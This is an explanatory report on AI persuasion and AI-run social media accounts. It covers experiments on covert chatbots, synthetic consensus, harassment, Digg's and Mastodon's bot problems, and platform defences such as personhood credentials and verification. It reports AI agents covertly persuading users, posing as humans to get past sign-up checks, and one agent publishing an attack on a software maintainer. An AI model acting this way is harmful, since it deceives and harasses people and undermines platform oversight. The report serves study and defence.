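The same abilities can correct false beliefs. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* cites a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. That is larger than the effect of the basic income conversation, even though people often hold conspiracy beliefs firmly. One of the best-known of these trials, by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in 2024, still found an effect two months later. In the contest with canvassers, an AI also raised about 15 pence more for Save the Children from each £1 bonus that participants could give away, though neither the AI's nor the canvassers' effect on giving was detectable about four and a half months later.

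A health agency could use a labelled account to answer rumours about a vaccine, and the label would probably make its answers only slightly less persuasive. But Costello and colleagues reported in 2026 that models can also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories. Whether the persuasion is beneficial depends on the operator's goal and on whether the claims are true. A general warning about AI persuasion might also make honest corrections less persuasive. Orchinik and Rand did not test this and recommend that future studies do so.

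### From a paid conversation to a feed

On a feed, nobody pays users to finish an argument. They see a reply for a few seconds, next to other replies that may contradict it, and most scroll on. To estimate the effect on a whole population, multiply the effect on people who complete a conversation by the share of people who do so:

average shift = share who complete a conversation × effect on those who do

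If a conversation moves people by 5 points and 1% of users complete one, the average shift across all users is 0.01 × 5 = 0.05 points. On a platform with ten million users, 100,000 people would move by 5 points and the rest would not move. If a third of the effect survives a month, the average falls below 0.02 points. Such small averages can still matter, depending on how the harm adds up.

The formula leaves out people who only glance at the exchange. If another 30% of users skim it and each moves by 0.1 points, they add 0.03 points to the average, more than half as much as the full conversations. A 0.1-point shift is far too small for most experiments to detect, so brief exposure may have an effect even when they find none. The 1% may also differ from paid participants. People who argue about politics with strangers may hold firmer views than people who answer surveys for money.

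The eight-week experiment measured both parts of the formula in ordinary use, though with a private assistant rather than a feed. It assigned 3,160 American voters either to an ordinary chatbot or to one that covertly argued against their view of a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The covert chatbot moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth as much as the single open conversation did. Limited reach explains part of the difference, since four in ten people assigned to the covert chatbot never saw it mention a basic income.

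Reach explains only part of the difference. Assignment to the covert chatbot raised the share of people who had at least one persuasive exchange by 51 percentage points. If each of them had shifted as much as participants did after the open conversation, the average shift would have been 0.51 × 0.36 = 0.18, five times what the researchers found. The covert mentions were shorter (a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation) and came up while people were busy with something else. Some of their effect also had weeks to fade, whereas the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately.

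An AI-run account could be more or less persuasive than an assistant. It can search for people who are already discussing a subject instead of waiting for someone to raise it, but its replies are usually short. In the contest with debaters, brief and slow messages removed the AI's advantage over the best humans but still left an effect of roughly 10 points after about six exchanges. On a feed, a lack of time and attention would probably reduce an account's effect much more than the quality of its arguments would.

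Experiments with short comments mostly find that opinions change little. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), people read three brief comments from other participants, and their opinions moved only slightly, towards the middle. *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026) tested real user comments under Facebook advertisements, on people who did not know they were in an experiment. Advertisements with opposing comments drew more reactions and clicks than those with supportive ones. Reactions and clicks are evidence about attention, and a hostile reply may bring its target more visitors. *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* found that awards from bots on Reddit did not make the recipients more active, but an award is a much weaker intervention than an argument.

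An operator with many accounts can also try to create a synthetic consensus, a false appearance of wide agreement. The experiments above provide little evidence about this because they mostly tested one persuader at a time. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, Sasaki and Inaba (2025) put 480 people in Japan into text chats about healthy eating with an AI persuader. In some chats, a second AI agent started out doubtful alongside the participant. Participants changed their attitudes more than with the persuader alone when this agent accepted the argument, and less when it stayed unconvinced. Sasaki and Inaba also describe earlier work in which adding more persuaders on the same side made people feel alienated and persuaded fewer of them.

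This suggests that the opinions other accounts appear to hold can matter more than the number of accounts. A moderator who looks only for accounts that agree from the start could miss a staged conversion, in which one account pretends to doubt and then gives in to another. The evidence is limited, though, because few people object to healthy eating and the chats included no persuader for the other side. A more realistic test could use software that inserts invented posts into Reddit's real interface for consenting participants. Researchers could vary how many AI accounts agree, leave genuine opposing replies in place, let people scroll past, and ask for their opinions a month later.

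## Measuring harm that is spread thin and adds up

A short reply from an AI-run account probably changes most readers' opinions very little, if at all. Whether such accounts seriously damage public debate therefore depends on how many people they reach and how often.

Diffuse harm is spread across so many people that each person's share is small or unnoticeable. Suppose an AI-run account falsely announces that a morning train is cancelled, and 300,000 commuters each lose five minutes. Together they lose 25,000 hours because of this single post, but nobody loses enough to complain about. Cumulative harm becomes serious through repetition. Suppose a few AI-run accounts send one town councillor a sneering reply every day. Each reply is easy to ignore and breaks no rule, but after a year of them she decides not to stand again. This harm is cumulative but not diffuse, because one person bears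 all of it.

Measuring diffuse harm means adding up small effects across many people, and measuring cumulative harm means following the same people over time. A moderator who judges posts one by one doesn't measure either kind. A long campaign aimed at a whole electorate could cause both.

Repeated effects can also fade as fast as they build up. If each week of exposure moves average opinion by 0.1 points and 90% of any shift remains the following week, the total levels off at 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1 point. If only half remains, it levels off at 0.2 points.

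### The steps in the argument about AI swarms

In a January 2026 *Science* article on AI swarms, Schroeder and colleagues describe several ways such effects could damage democracy. They call these "conditional claims that may materialize", most likely on platforms that reward engagement over authenticity, but they describe parts of some as already happening.

| Step | What would happen | Status according to Schroeder and colleagues |
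|---|---|---|
| Synthetic consensus | One operator's accounts express the same view in several communities, and readers take it for the majority view | Conditional, though simple botnets already repeat messages to simulate agreement |
| Loss of independence | People copy the apparent majority, so their opinions no longer add separate information | Conditional for swarms, though earlier campaigns have already weakened independence |
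| Harassment | Thousands of personas abuse a politician, journalist or researcher and adapt to the target's responses | Conditional |
| Withdrawal | Targets leave public life, and other people fall silent or move to private groups | Conditional for targets, but the move to private groups is under way |
| Distrust of real people | Users doubt that anyone is human and accuse real people of being bots | Trust is already falling, but the accusations are conditional |
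| Contaminated training data | Developers train new models on fabricated text | Operators appear to be trying this, but the effect on models is conditional |

Some of these steps can happen without the others. Harassment can drive a journalist away even if nobody mistakes the abuse for majority opinion. Schroeder and colleagues also expect some counter-trends, such as a return to accountable news outlets, and note that platforms would lose money if users left in large numbers.

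### Apparent majorities

*Forged Examples as Disinformation* (Zerback and Töpfl, 2021) experimentally tested astroturfing comments, which imitate grassroots support, and found that only a few were enough to bias readers' impressions of public opinion. It also tested three ways of preparing readers for such comments, and only one worked, for a short time.

People can misjudge public opinion without changing their own views. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, brief peer comments hardly changed readers' opinions. People also respond inconsistently to majorities they know are artificial. Sasaki and Inaba review experiments with groups of robots, and people conformed in some but not in others. A covert operator avoids that uncertainty by presenting the accounts as human.

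Comments can do damage even if every one of them is true, by making people's judgments less independent. Averaging many people's estimates works well because their errors partly cancel, but shared errors do not cancel. If the errors of 1,000 people have a pairwise correlation of r, their average is as accurate as that of 1,000 / (1 + 999r) independent people. If r is only 0.1, perhaps because they have all read the same comments, that is about ten people.

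Following a bot can also make people's beliefs more accurate. *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025) describes an experiment in which a bot with accurate beliefs joined participants' networks. About 70% of participants followed it at least once, and its followers tended to move closer to the truth. The bot influenced participants even though they were partly aware that it was artificial, so suspicion alone may not protect people from a bot that is wrong.

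Adding more AI participants does not always increase their influence on what a group agrees on. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of 24. Over 40 rounds, software randomly paired members, who described the same abstract shape and then saw how similar their descriptions were. With three agents in the group, the final descriptions were 8% more alike than in all-human groups, and the groups tended to settle on people's wording. With eight agents, the descriptions were 23% less alike, and with twelve, 15% less. With eighteen, agreement was strong again, but the six people had largely replaced descriptions such as "a sitting rabbit" with the agents' lists of triangles and squares. People in those groups also agreed less with the final description.

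The researchers connect this to malicious swarms, but their agents were trying to match their partners and had no view to promote. An operator's accounts would probably adapt less to others. When the researchers told eight agents to keep their own wording, agreement in the group fell by almost another 10%. Describing a shape also involves no politics or loyalty, so the proportions at which the effects changed may not apply to a real forum.

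### Simulations of tipping points

Much smaller proportions of bots can sway opinion in computer simulations. The most quoted result comes from *Are social bots a real threat?* (Ross, Pilz and colleagues, 2019), which modelled the "spiral of silence", the theory that people stop expressing an opinion when they think they are in the minority. In a highly polarised network, bots that made up 2–4% of participants could tip the opinion climate in two out of three cases.

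In the model described in The Star's *How social bots tip the scales in public debate on social media* (2019), a few bots raised their side's chances of coming out on top from 50% without bots to 66%. The effect depended on the bots' position in the network and on how densely connected the network was. The model measured which opinion people expressed, and people who fall silent may keep their opinion and still vote.

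Other simulations give different answers because they make different assumptions:

- In *Carthago Delenda Est* (2024), bots made up 10% of the network and never changed their minds. When their opinions were distributed like those of the humans, they slowed the spread of the majority view but did not stop it. When half the bots were negative and half neutral, they mostly halted it.
- Keijzer and Mäs (2021), in *The strength of weak bots*, found that a bot with few contacts that posted rarely could spread its beliefs further than a busy, well-connected one. The busy bot changed its contacts so much that their own friends stopped listening to them.
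- *Political Propagation of Social Botnets* (2022) cites "experiments" in which 5–10% of bots made their view dominant among more than two thirds of users. The work it cites, by Cheng and colleagues, was also a simulation.

These models show what would follow if people behaved as the programmers assumed. Replacing the simple rules with language models does not solve the problem. In the study that tested peer comments, language models given personas matching the 391 participants simulated their changes of opinion poorly. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) also warns that language-model agents behave inconsistently and with bias in social simulations. An integrity team can use simulations to find out which network positions deserve attention, but it shouldn't adopt 2% or 10% as a safety limit.

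### Harassment and withdrawal

The evidence that AI-run accounts harass people is limited to a few cases. One agent published an attack on the matplotlib maintainer, and OpenAI described a Chinese effort in which fake accounts reported dissidents to platforms. Neither case involved thousands of personas adapting to one target, which is what Schroeder and colleagues fear.

Better evidence supports the idea that people keep quiet when they feel outnumbered. *Spiral of Silence in Large Language Model Agents* (2025) cites a 2014 Pew survey in which social media users were much more likely to voice opinions if they thought their network agreed with them. A survey can't establish that perceived agreement made them speak, since outspoken people may choose like-minded friends.

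Contact from a labelled bot might also slightly discourage people from posting. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Reddit users who received an award from a labelled bot, supposedly by lottery, wrote fewer comments and posts over the next 12 hours than users who received nothing (p = 0.027). But the researchers made many comparisons and did not correct for them, so this difference could easily be due to chance.

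### Trust in real people

Experiments on whether people trust each other less once they suspect AI have had mixed results. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) describes two of them. In 2019, Jakesch and colleagues showed participants human-written Airbnb profiles. Participants trusted hosts less if the hosts were labeled as having used an AI writing assistant. In a larger 2024 experiment, Li and Yang put AI labels on human-written content and on AI-generated misinformation. The labels did not significantly affect how accurate or credible readers found either.

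*Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites 13 experiments, with more than 3,000 participants in total, in which disclosing AI use reduced trust. It also describes the "Replicant Effect", in which readers penalise suspected AI text mainly when they believe the material is a mix of AI and human writing. Social platforms now have that mix, so people who write formally could be trusted less because of other people's bots.

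According to *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?* (2026), an experiment by Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan found that marking a post as AI-generated made nearby unlabelled posts seem more authentic. Labels may therefore help real people, but also any AI-run account whose posts aren't labelled.

Awareness of bots therefore plausibly lowers trust in humans, but the size of this effect on a real platform is unknown. Participants in these experiments answered questions about particular posts or profiles, not about their trust in people generally. Trust in the media, science and government was also falling before language models existed, so its decline can't all be due to AI-run accounts.

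### Training data

The evidence on contaminated training data is about operators' apparent intent. Schroeder and colleagues point to the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which duplicates articles across hundreds of web domains. The sites are awkward to use and have few human visitors, which suggests that they are meant mainly for the software that collects text for AI developers. This does not establish how much of the material developers keep, or whether it changes their models' answers. If it does, the harm could reach people who have never seen a fake account, through false claims from an assistant they trust.

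### The cost to people who run communities

Some of the clearest damage is extra work. Kyle Kingsbury helps run a Mastodon server for roughly six hundred members of the queer leather community. Applicants write a sentence or two about their connection to the community, and in almost six years this had kept out all but a handful of spam accounts. Then an applicant named mrfr sent a fluent paragraph about consent and classic leather gear. Kingsbury thought it sounded slightly machine-written but approved it, because some applications from real people sound that way too. A few hours later the account posted an advertisement for a report on graphene batteries.

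Accounts with the same name had applied to other servers, with text adapted to each one. One of these servers had only seven users, so the spam would hardly have been worth a person's time. Kingsbury strongly suspects that a language model wrote the applications, but has no proof. The operator carelessly reused the name and linked every account to the same website, so the servers' administrators recognised the pattern as soon as they compared applications.

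A count of harmful posts would record this as one advertisement, but the larger harm comes from having to screen applications. Suppose a server gets 20 real applications a week and a volunteer spends three minutes on each, which takes an hour. If generated applications raise the number to 200, the volunteer needs ten hours and still can't reliably tell which are real. A wrong rejection may cut someone off from a community they can't find elsewhere. Kingsbury fears that forums like this one will become untenable, perhaps within five or ten years. That is one moderator's guess, and application forms still seem to keep out some operators, as at The Wandering Shop.

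Digg, a news site where users voted on links, opened a relaunched version to the public on 14 January 2026, according to TechSpot (2026), and took it offline two months later, blaming bots. In Digg's *A Hard Reset, and What Comes Next* (2026), its chief executive, Justin Mezzell, wrote that the site had banned tens of thousands of accounts and used its own tools and outside vendors, but that "None of it was enough." He argued that a community platform has lost its foundation when its votes and comments can't be trusted.

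9to5Mac's *Digg shuts down two months after highly anticipated return* attributes the closure to bots, but the statement itself also says that the company failed to find a product people wanted, underestimated their loyalty to existing platforms, and offered an unimaginative alternative. Reuters' *Digg cuts jobs after facing AI bot surge* (2026) mentions both the competition and the bots.

Digg's statement doesn't separate AI agents from simpler automated accounts, or give the number of real users. The first spammers came because links from Digg still helped websites rank on Google, which would have attracted simpler bots too. Digg was also laying off staff, which gave it a reason to stress a problem that affects the whole internet. The case is therefore good evidence that automated accounts can make votes useless to a young platform, but not that Digg would have survived without them. Engadget's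 *Digg is back again, this time to aggregate AI news* reports that the new version follows 1,000 people in AI on X, which suggests that Digg now relies on a list of known people to decide what matters.

### What the 2016 exposure study can rule out

The strongest evidence against large political effects predates AI-run accounts. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users several times around the 2016 election and collected the posts in their feeds. 1% of the users accounted for 70% of the exposures to Russian accounts, and 10% accounted for 98%. In the last month of the campaign, the average user had about four Russian posts a day in their feed, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. Self-described strong Republicans, who probably supported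 Donald Trump already, had about nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents.

Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in opinions, perceived polarisation or votes. Schroeder and colleagues summarise this as no detectable effect on "opinions or turnout", which is slightly too broad because the voting analysis grouped people who stayed at home with those who switched candidates or chose a third party.

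The best estimate was that exposure lowered Trump's vote by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from a fall of 1.15 points to a rise of 0.78. This is useful evidence against a large effect, but it does not rule out an effect of 0.1 points in either direction. The top of the interval is also slightly above Trump's 0.77-point winning margin in Wisconsin.

The study has other limits. Its results for heavy exposure depend on about 15 people, one per cent of the 1,496 in the sample. It did not assign exposure at random, and its data cover only Twitter posts, not other platforms or the hacking of the Democratic Party. It counted retweets by ordinary users, which accounted for most exposures, but could not measure later conversations or any loss of faith in elections when Americans learned about the campaign.

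Low reach is still a serious objection to the more alarming claims about swarms, because most of the recent covert campaigns also attracted little genuine attention. AI-run accounts might spread exposure more evenly by joining conversations in many communities, but no one has shown this yet.

### Why a shift of 0.1 points is so hard to detect

Suppose an experiment compares people who do and don't encounter AI-run accounts, and 50% of the second group support a candidate. The number of people it needs in each group is:

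people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares supporting the candidate in the two groups. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 gives the study 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. To detect a rise from 50% to 50.1%, the study needs about 7.84 × 0.5 / 0.001², or 3.9 million, people in each group.

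| People in each group | Smallest shift detectable with 80% power | The same shift among 100 million voters |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.3 points | 6.3 million people |
| 10,000 | 2.0 points | 2 million |
| 100,000 | 0.63 points | 630,000 |
| 1 million | 0.20 points | 200,000 |
| 3.9 million | 0.10 points | 100,000 |

A shift too small for almost any study to detect can still involve 100,000 people, enough to decide a close election if they live in the right places.

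With 10,000 people in each group, a study of a real 0.1-point shift would produce a significant result only about 5% of the time, about as often as if the accounts had no effect. A null result is therefore likely either way and can't settle whether the shift exists. A significant result would also be misleading, because the estimate would have to be at least 1.4 points, fourteen times the true shift, and would point in the wrong direction about one time in three.

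This calculation is not a reason to assume that the shift is real. It applies equally to anything that reaches 100 million voters, such as a new font on a news website, and it isn't evidence that the font moves 100,000 votes. An undetected effect could also go against the operator, as the best estimate for 2016 did, and rival campaigns may cancel each other out. A claim that a harmful shift occurred needs separate evidence, such as an experiment on one of the steps. A null result supports at most an upper limit, for example that the effect was probably below 2 points. How seriously to take possible effects below that limit is a question about risk that more statistics won't resolve.

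Real experiments can need more or fewer people than the table suggests. If only a tenth of the exposed group sees the accounts, and those people shift by 0.1 points, the group's average shift is 0.01 points and the study needs a hundred times as many people. If people in the two groups talk to one another, the difference between the groups shrinks further. Asking everyone's opinion beforehand reduces the number needed. If earlier answers have a correlation of 0.9 with later ones, the requirement falls from 3.9 million people in each group to about 750,000. Effects that accumulate are also easier to find, since detecting a total shift of one point takes only about 39,000 people in each group.

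### What can be measured instead

Researchers can start with outcomes other than votes. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) proposes measuring perceived consensus, the reach of corrections, trust in institutions, political participation and the spread of online stories into offline conversation. Several of these come before votes in the causal chain, so the effects on them should be larger. If fake comments raise the share of readers who think most people agree with a claim from 50% to 55%, a study needs only about 1,600 people in each group to detect the increase.

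A platform or an outside researcher could collect the following:

- **Perceived and actual opinion.** Ask a random sample of members what share of the community holds a view, and ask another sample, anonymously, whether they hold it. A gap that widens when a suspected network becomes active is evidence of synthetic consensus.
- **Independent support.** Count the operators behind the comments on one side, as far as technical traces allow, as well as the accounts.
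- **Participation.** Check whether people who receive a burst of hostile replies post less over the next three months than similar people who don't, and whether newcomers return after their first post.
- **False suspicion.** Record how often users accuse accounts that the platform has verified as human. Public bot checkers can help, and *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?* found that suspicion was more reliable when many people had independently checked the same account.
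- **Moderators' work.** Record hours spent, applications per week, and the share of rejections that moderators reverse on appeal.
- **Model answers.** Put the same questions about a network's false claims to each new version of the main AI models.

Measuring cumulative effects requires surveying the same people more than once. *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) does this on a small scale. Participants discuss a topic with three AI agents and record their opinion and confidence after each of four cycles, while the agents oppose them, split among themselves, or gradually change sides. A longer study could repeat this weekly and keep surveying participants for a few months after the agents stop, to measure how much of the effect lasts.

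Most of these figures are of little use without earlier ones to compare them with. If a server's moderators start recording their hours only after the first wave of fake applications, they can't tell how much work the wave added, so they need to start before anyone suspects a campaign.

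## Choosing what a platform should do

A platform can act against an AI-run account at several points, from the sign-up form to the ranking of its posts. Checks at sign-up can stop an operator before the first post, but every new user has to pass them. Later measures affect fewer honest users, but by then the account may have been posting for months.

### Checks at sign-up

Most sign-up checks require something that is easy to supply once but tedious to supply a thousand times, such as a phone number, a solved puzzle or a card payment. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) finds weaknesses in all of these. Operators can get virtual phone numbers and virtual cards, and AI can solve the puzzles and fake a selfie with an identity card. Fees also burden honest users, especially those with little money, and a platform that collects identity documents has to keep them safe.

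A weak check can still stop a bot whose operator isn't paying attention. Andy, the agent that mastodon.social suspended, reported that its sign-ups to three other Mastodon servers stalled at a puzzle it could not solve with code. A person could have solved it in seconds. The written applications that many small servers rely on seem to work less well. AI bots were overwhelming them, according to fediversereport, which covers Mastodon and connected networks.

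Reddit plans to go further and require people to log in even to read, according to Slashdot's *Reddit Will Force Everyone to Log In* (2026). That may reduce scraping, but it wouldn't stop AI-run accounts from posting, because they already have logins.

A sign-up check is failing if the accounts that pass it are as likely to be abusive as accounts created before the check was introduced, or if the black-market price of an account doesn't rise.

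### Proof of personhood

Proof of personhood is a check that an account belongs to one real human, ideally without revealing which one. Adler and colleagues propose doing this with personhood credentials, which rely on AI being unable to pass as a person offline or forge modern cryptography. Here is how a credential might work for Petra, the home baker who talks to Crumb Desk.

1. Petra applies to an issuer, such as a government office. The issuer checks that she is a real person and that it has not given her a credential before. It might use her passport, her tax number or a scan of her irises.
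2. The issuer puts a signed credential on her phone and keeps as little information about her as it can.
3. When the baking site asks for proof, her phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that shows a statement to be true without revealing anything else. The statement here is that the phone holds a valid credential from this issuer.
4. The phone also computes a code from the credential and the site's name. The baking site gets the same code every time, so it would notice if she signed up twice. A news site gets a different code, so the two sites cannot match her accounts, even with the issuer's help.
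5. The credential expires after a while, or Petra has to confirm that she still holds it, which limits the use of stolen ones.

The site learns only that Petra is a person and whether she has signed up before. If it bans her, she cannot return with the same credential. Adler and colleagues prefer several issuers to one, because a single issuer would have too much power. If a site accepts five issuers and allows two accounts per credential, one person can run at most ten accounts. Ten accounts are enough to distort a discussion on a small forum, but far fewer than the thousand behind the Malaysian election platform.

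**Current use.** The best-known system is World ID, which scans people's irises with a device called the Orb. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, co-founded the company behind it. About 17.9 million people had signed up by April 2026, roughly 1.1 million of them in North America, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that Zoom, Docusign and Tinder have announced support for parts of the system. Since 17.9 million is about 0.2% of the world's population, a large platform that required an Orb scan would exclude nearly everyone. The company laid off staff in June, according to TechSpot's *Sam Altman's other startup is laying off workers* (2026), which is another reason not to depend on it alone.

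A platform that wants to use World ID to limit accounts per person needs "Proof of Human", which requires an Orb scan. The World ID app, available in more than 150 countries since October, handles three kinds of proof, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries*, and only this one is meant to show that someone is a unique person. "Proof of Presence" needs just a quick check on a phone, and "Proof of Attributes" confirms details such as age from government documents.

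**Rented and stolen credentials.** World credentials were on sale for as little as $30 before the project's full launch, according to The Block's *Sam Altman's Worldcoin rolls out fresh measures to combat black market* (2023). Biometric Update notes that the original Chinese report did not establish whether the iris scans on offer were genuine, but the company said it had detected several hundred cases of fraud. That is few compared with the 1.7 million people who had signed up by then, though it excludes any fraud the company missed. At $30 each, a thousand credentials would cost $30,000, which might deter an individual but not a state.

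Adler and colleagues also expect that if a credential can verify any number of accounts, "authentication farms" will emerge, in which people verify accounts and hand them over to AI. Limiting the number of accounts per credential makes this more expensive. But the threat of a ban deters people from renting out a credential only if they want to use the site themselves, so it wouldn't stop someone with no interest in baking from renting out access to a baking forum.

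**Exclusion.** About 850 million people have no official identity document, and 3.3 billion have no official digital identity for online transactions, according to figures that Adler and colleagues cite. Refugees may struggle to get or keep a credential, and a hostile government could deny one to dissidents. Paying people to enrol improves coverage, but EPIC, an American privacy group, objects to buying iris scans from people who need the money. It quotes a bus terminal worker in Nairobi who was interested in the iris-scanning Orb because "life isn't easy".

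**Surveillance.** The cryptography stops sites from matching credentials, but they can still recognise Petra by her browser or network address. A dishonest site could also ask for a photo of her passport and pretend the credential requires it. Enrolment is also risky if the issuer collects biometric data. Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption* lists nine places, including Brazil, Germany and Kenya, that have investigated World's system over privacy or banned some of it.

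**A verified human who lets an agent post.** A credential shows that a person once passed a check, but not who is writing now. Adler and colleagues accept that someone could hand a verified account to an agent. They argue that one such account does much less damage than many, and that the platform would still have to look for signs of automation, such as activity at all hours. Proof of personhood therefore limits how many accounts an operator can run, but doesn't show whether a person reviews the posts. The operator of MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked the matplotlib maintainer, was apparently one person with one agent, and would have passed a personhood check.

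The same credential could make that person answerable for the agent. A site could let Petra register an agent under her credential and suspend her if it misbehaves. *AI Identity* (2026) describes similar proposed credentials that tie an agent to its human or corporate owner. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) argues that people should be as free to use a platform through an agent as through any browser they choose, provided the agent is transparent. It also argues that platforms should restrict agents only in proportion to the problem. The argument for free use is stronger for reading than for posting, because a reply from an agent takes up other people's time. A reasonable compromise is to allow registered agents, label them, and count them towards their owner's account limit.

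For now, a platform would do better to make proof of personhood optional, with a badge or a higher posting limit for those who use it, than to require it from everyone. Even an optional badge may lead readers to distrust people who don't have one. The proof of personhood system is failing if verified accounts keep turning up in the networks the platform removes.

### Limits on new accounts

A platform can limit how often a new account can post, share links, vote and send private messages, and relax the limits as the account builds up a normal history. These limits have little effect on most honest newcomers, but they can silence someone who joins because of an emergency, such as a flood in their street.

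Limits apply to each account, so they are of little use if operators can easily get many accounts. A thousand accounts limited to five comments a day can still post 5,000 comments a day. Operators can also wait until the limits on new accounts no longer apply, as the age of the fox8 accounts suggests, or use stored accounts like the dormant ones Meta found. Old Reddit accounts are also for sale, according to Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026). It would therefore make sense to apply the same limits to an old account that becomes active after a long silence.

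The evidence for limits on new accounts is mostly indirect. A platform could test them by randomly varying how long they last, then comparing later abuse and the share of real newcomers who give up. A burst of spam on the day the limits end would show that operators are waiting for them to expire.

### Labels for declared bots

Labels let a platform keep useful bots while making it clear to users that they are bots. On 25 March 2026, Reddit announced an "[App]" label for accounts that use automation in permitted ways, according to PPC Land. Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, said that anyone who sees the label will know they are "interacting with a machine, not a person", Social Media Today reports.

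Platforms differ in which AI-run accounts they accept:

| Platform | A declared AI-run account | What else the rules cover |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Allowed with a label if the automation is of a permitted kind | People may post AI-written text from their own accounts, unless a community forbids it |
| X | Allowed, and X has tags for "good bots" | Contributors to its Community Notes need a unique phone number, to deter fake accounts |
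| Facebook and Instagram (Meta) | Outside the ban on coordinated inauthentic behaviour if it works alone under a true identity | The same ban covers networks of false identities, whether people or software write the posts |
| mastodon.social | Banned, even with a label | Other Mastodon servers set their own rules |

A brief TechSpot comparison is the source for the tags on X, and a TechCrunch report quoted by Slashdot is the source for Reddit's rule that people may post AI-written text. On Mastodon, the server mastodon.social suspended Andy, but Andy could then post without trouble on another server, toot.wales.

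Reddit's rule depends on who runs the account, not on who writes the text. It is easier to enforce than a ban on AI writing, but if a model drafts every comment and a person approves fifty at once, the account could reasonably count as run by either a person or an app.

Labels barely change how persuasive a message is, but they show readers that an account is automated and give moderators a rule to enforce. However, they depend on honest operators, and a platform can easily discourage honesty. Andy says that one of the posts mastodon.social cited openly described Andy's memory files and operator. A community can legitimately ban all AI accounts, but a ban gives operators who stay anyway a reason to hide that their accounts are automated. A labeling scheme is failing if most of the automated accounts that reviewers find have no label.

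### Review of suspicious accounts

Reddit's March announcement also introduced a human check for accounts that look automated, for example because they post unusually fast. The check uses passkeys or Face ID for now, and accounts that fail may face restrictions, according to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*. Reddit said the check would be rare and was "not sitewide human verification", according to Biometric Update, and Novaknown reports that this was still the policy in November. The policy is narrower than Huffman suggested after the Zurich experiment, when he wrote that "we will need to know whether you are a human", as Social Media Today reported. Jen Wong, Reddit's chief operating officer, has suggested that some form of proof of human may become inevitable, according to Fortune.

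A passkey is a login key stored on a device and usually unlocked with a fingerprint, face or PIN. It is private and quick to use, but Huffman acknowledged that it shows only that a human probably did something, not that each account belongs to a different person. One person who spends a minute on each of 5,000 accounts could verify them all in about 83 hours. The check therefore hinders large operations but hardly affects small ones.

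Even a weak check can be much better than banning flagged accounts immediately. If a detector flags 10,000 accounts, half of them human, and 80% of the humans complete a verification request, the check saves 4,000 human accounts that an immediate ban would have removed.

| Response | Humans who lose their accounts | AI-run accounts removed |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate ban | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Verification, no AI-run account passes | 1,000 | 5,000 |
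| Verification, 20% of AI-run accounts pass | 1,000 | 4,000 |

In the last row, the check saves 4,000 people's accounts and lets 1,000 AI-run accounts stay. That is a good trade for most forums, but perhaps not if the AI-run accounts are sending death threats. Some of the 1,000 people who don't complete the check may have stopped using the site, but others may have an old phone, a disability that makes the check difficult, or a good reason to fear being identified. If a moderator reads appeals from this group of 1,000 and restores half of the accounts, the number of people wrongly removed falls to 500.

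Verification also takes time. If the platform gives people a week to respond and each AI-run account posts 20 times a day, the 5,000 accounts will publish 700,000 posts before the deadline. Pausing posts from every account awaiting verification prevents this, but also silences the real people until they respond.

Reddit removes an average of 100,000 bot and spam accounts a day, according to Shopifreaks' *Reddit launches human verification for suspected bot accounts* (2026). If 1% of those removals were mistakes, a thousand real people would lose their accounts every day. Schroeder and colleagues want companies to disclose promptly when they flag an account for coordinated behaviour, and to have a process for correcting false positives. Shadowbans prevent such corrections because people can't appeal a ban they don't know about. Telling users how to appeal, but not exactly what triggered the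 flag, would protect most of them without giving bot operators much help.

To find out whether review works, a platform should track how many bans it reverses and how many verified accounts it later removes for automation. It should also check a random sample of people who never responded, since they won't appear in the appeal figures.

### Removal of whole networks

If investigators find several accounts run by one operator, it is usually better to map the whole network before removing any of it. Reddit hid most of the Zurich team's accounts early on, but the rest stayed active. A network can do harm while investigators watch it, so they should act immediately on accounts that threaten or defraud people, even if this warns the operator.

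Fan clubs, protest movements and households can resemble deceptive networks, which puts honest users at risk of removal. One mistaken link between accounts can lead a platform to remove hundreds of people at once, so it should require at least two independent kinds of evidence, such as shared devices and a shared hidden sponsor, before removing a network.

Meta's discoveries show that platforms can identify large networks, but they don't show that the operators stop afterward. A platform could measure whether they do by recording how long the same websites, slogans or devices take to reappear and how large the new network grows. Personhood credentials would make it harder for operators to return, since they would need a new person for each replacement account, not just a new email address.

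### Changes to ranking

Platforms can use ranking to reduce what an operator gains from fake engagement without banning anyone. Schroeder and colleagues propose discounting synthetic engagement in both ranking and ad revenue sharing. A platform could count votes from accounts that appear to share an operator as a single vote. It could also weight each vote by the estimated chance that it is independent, so that twenty votes with a weight of 0.1 each would count as two.

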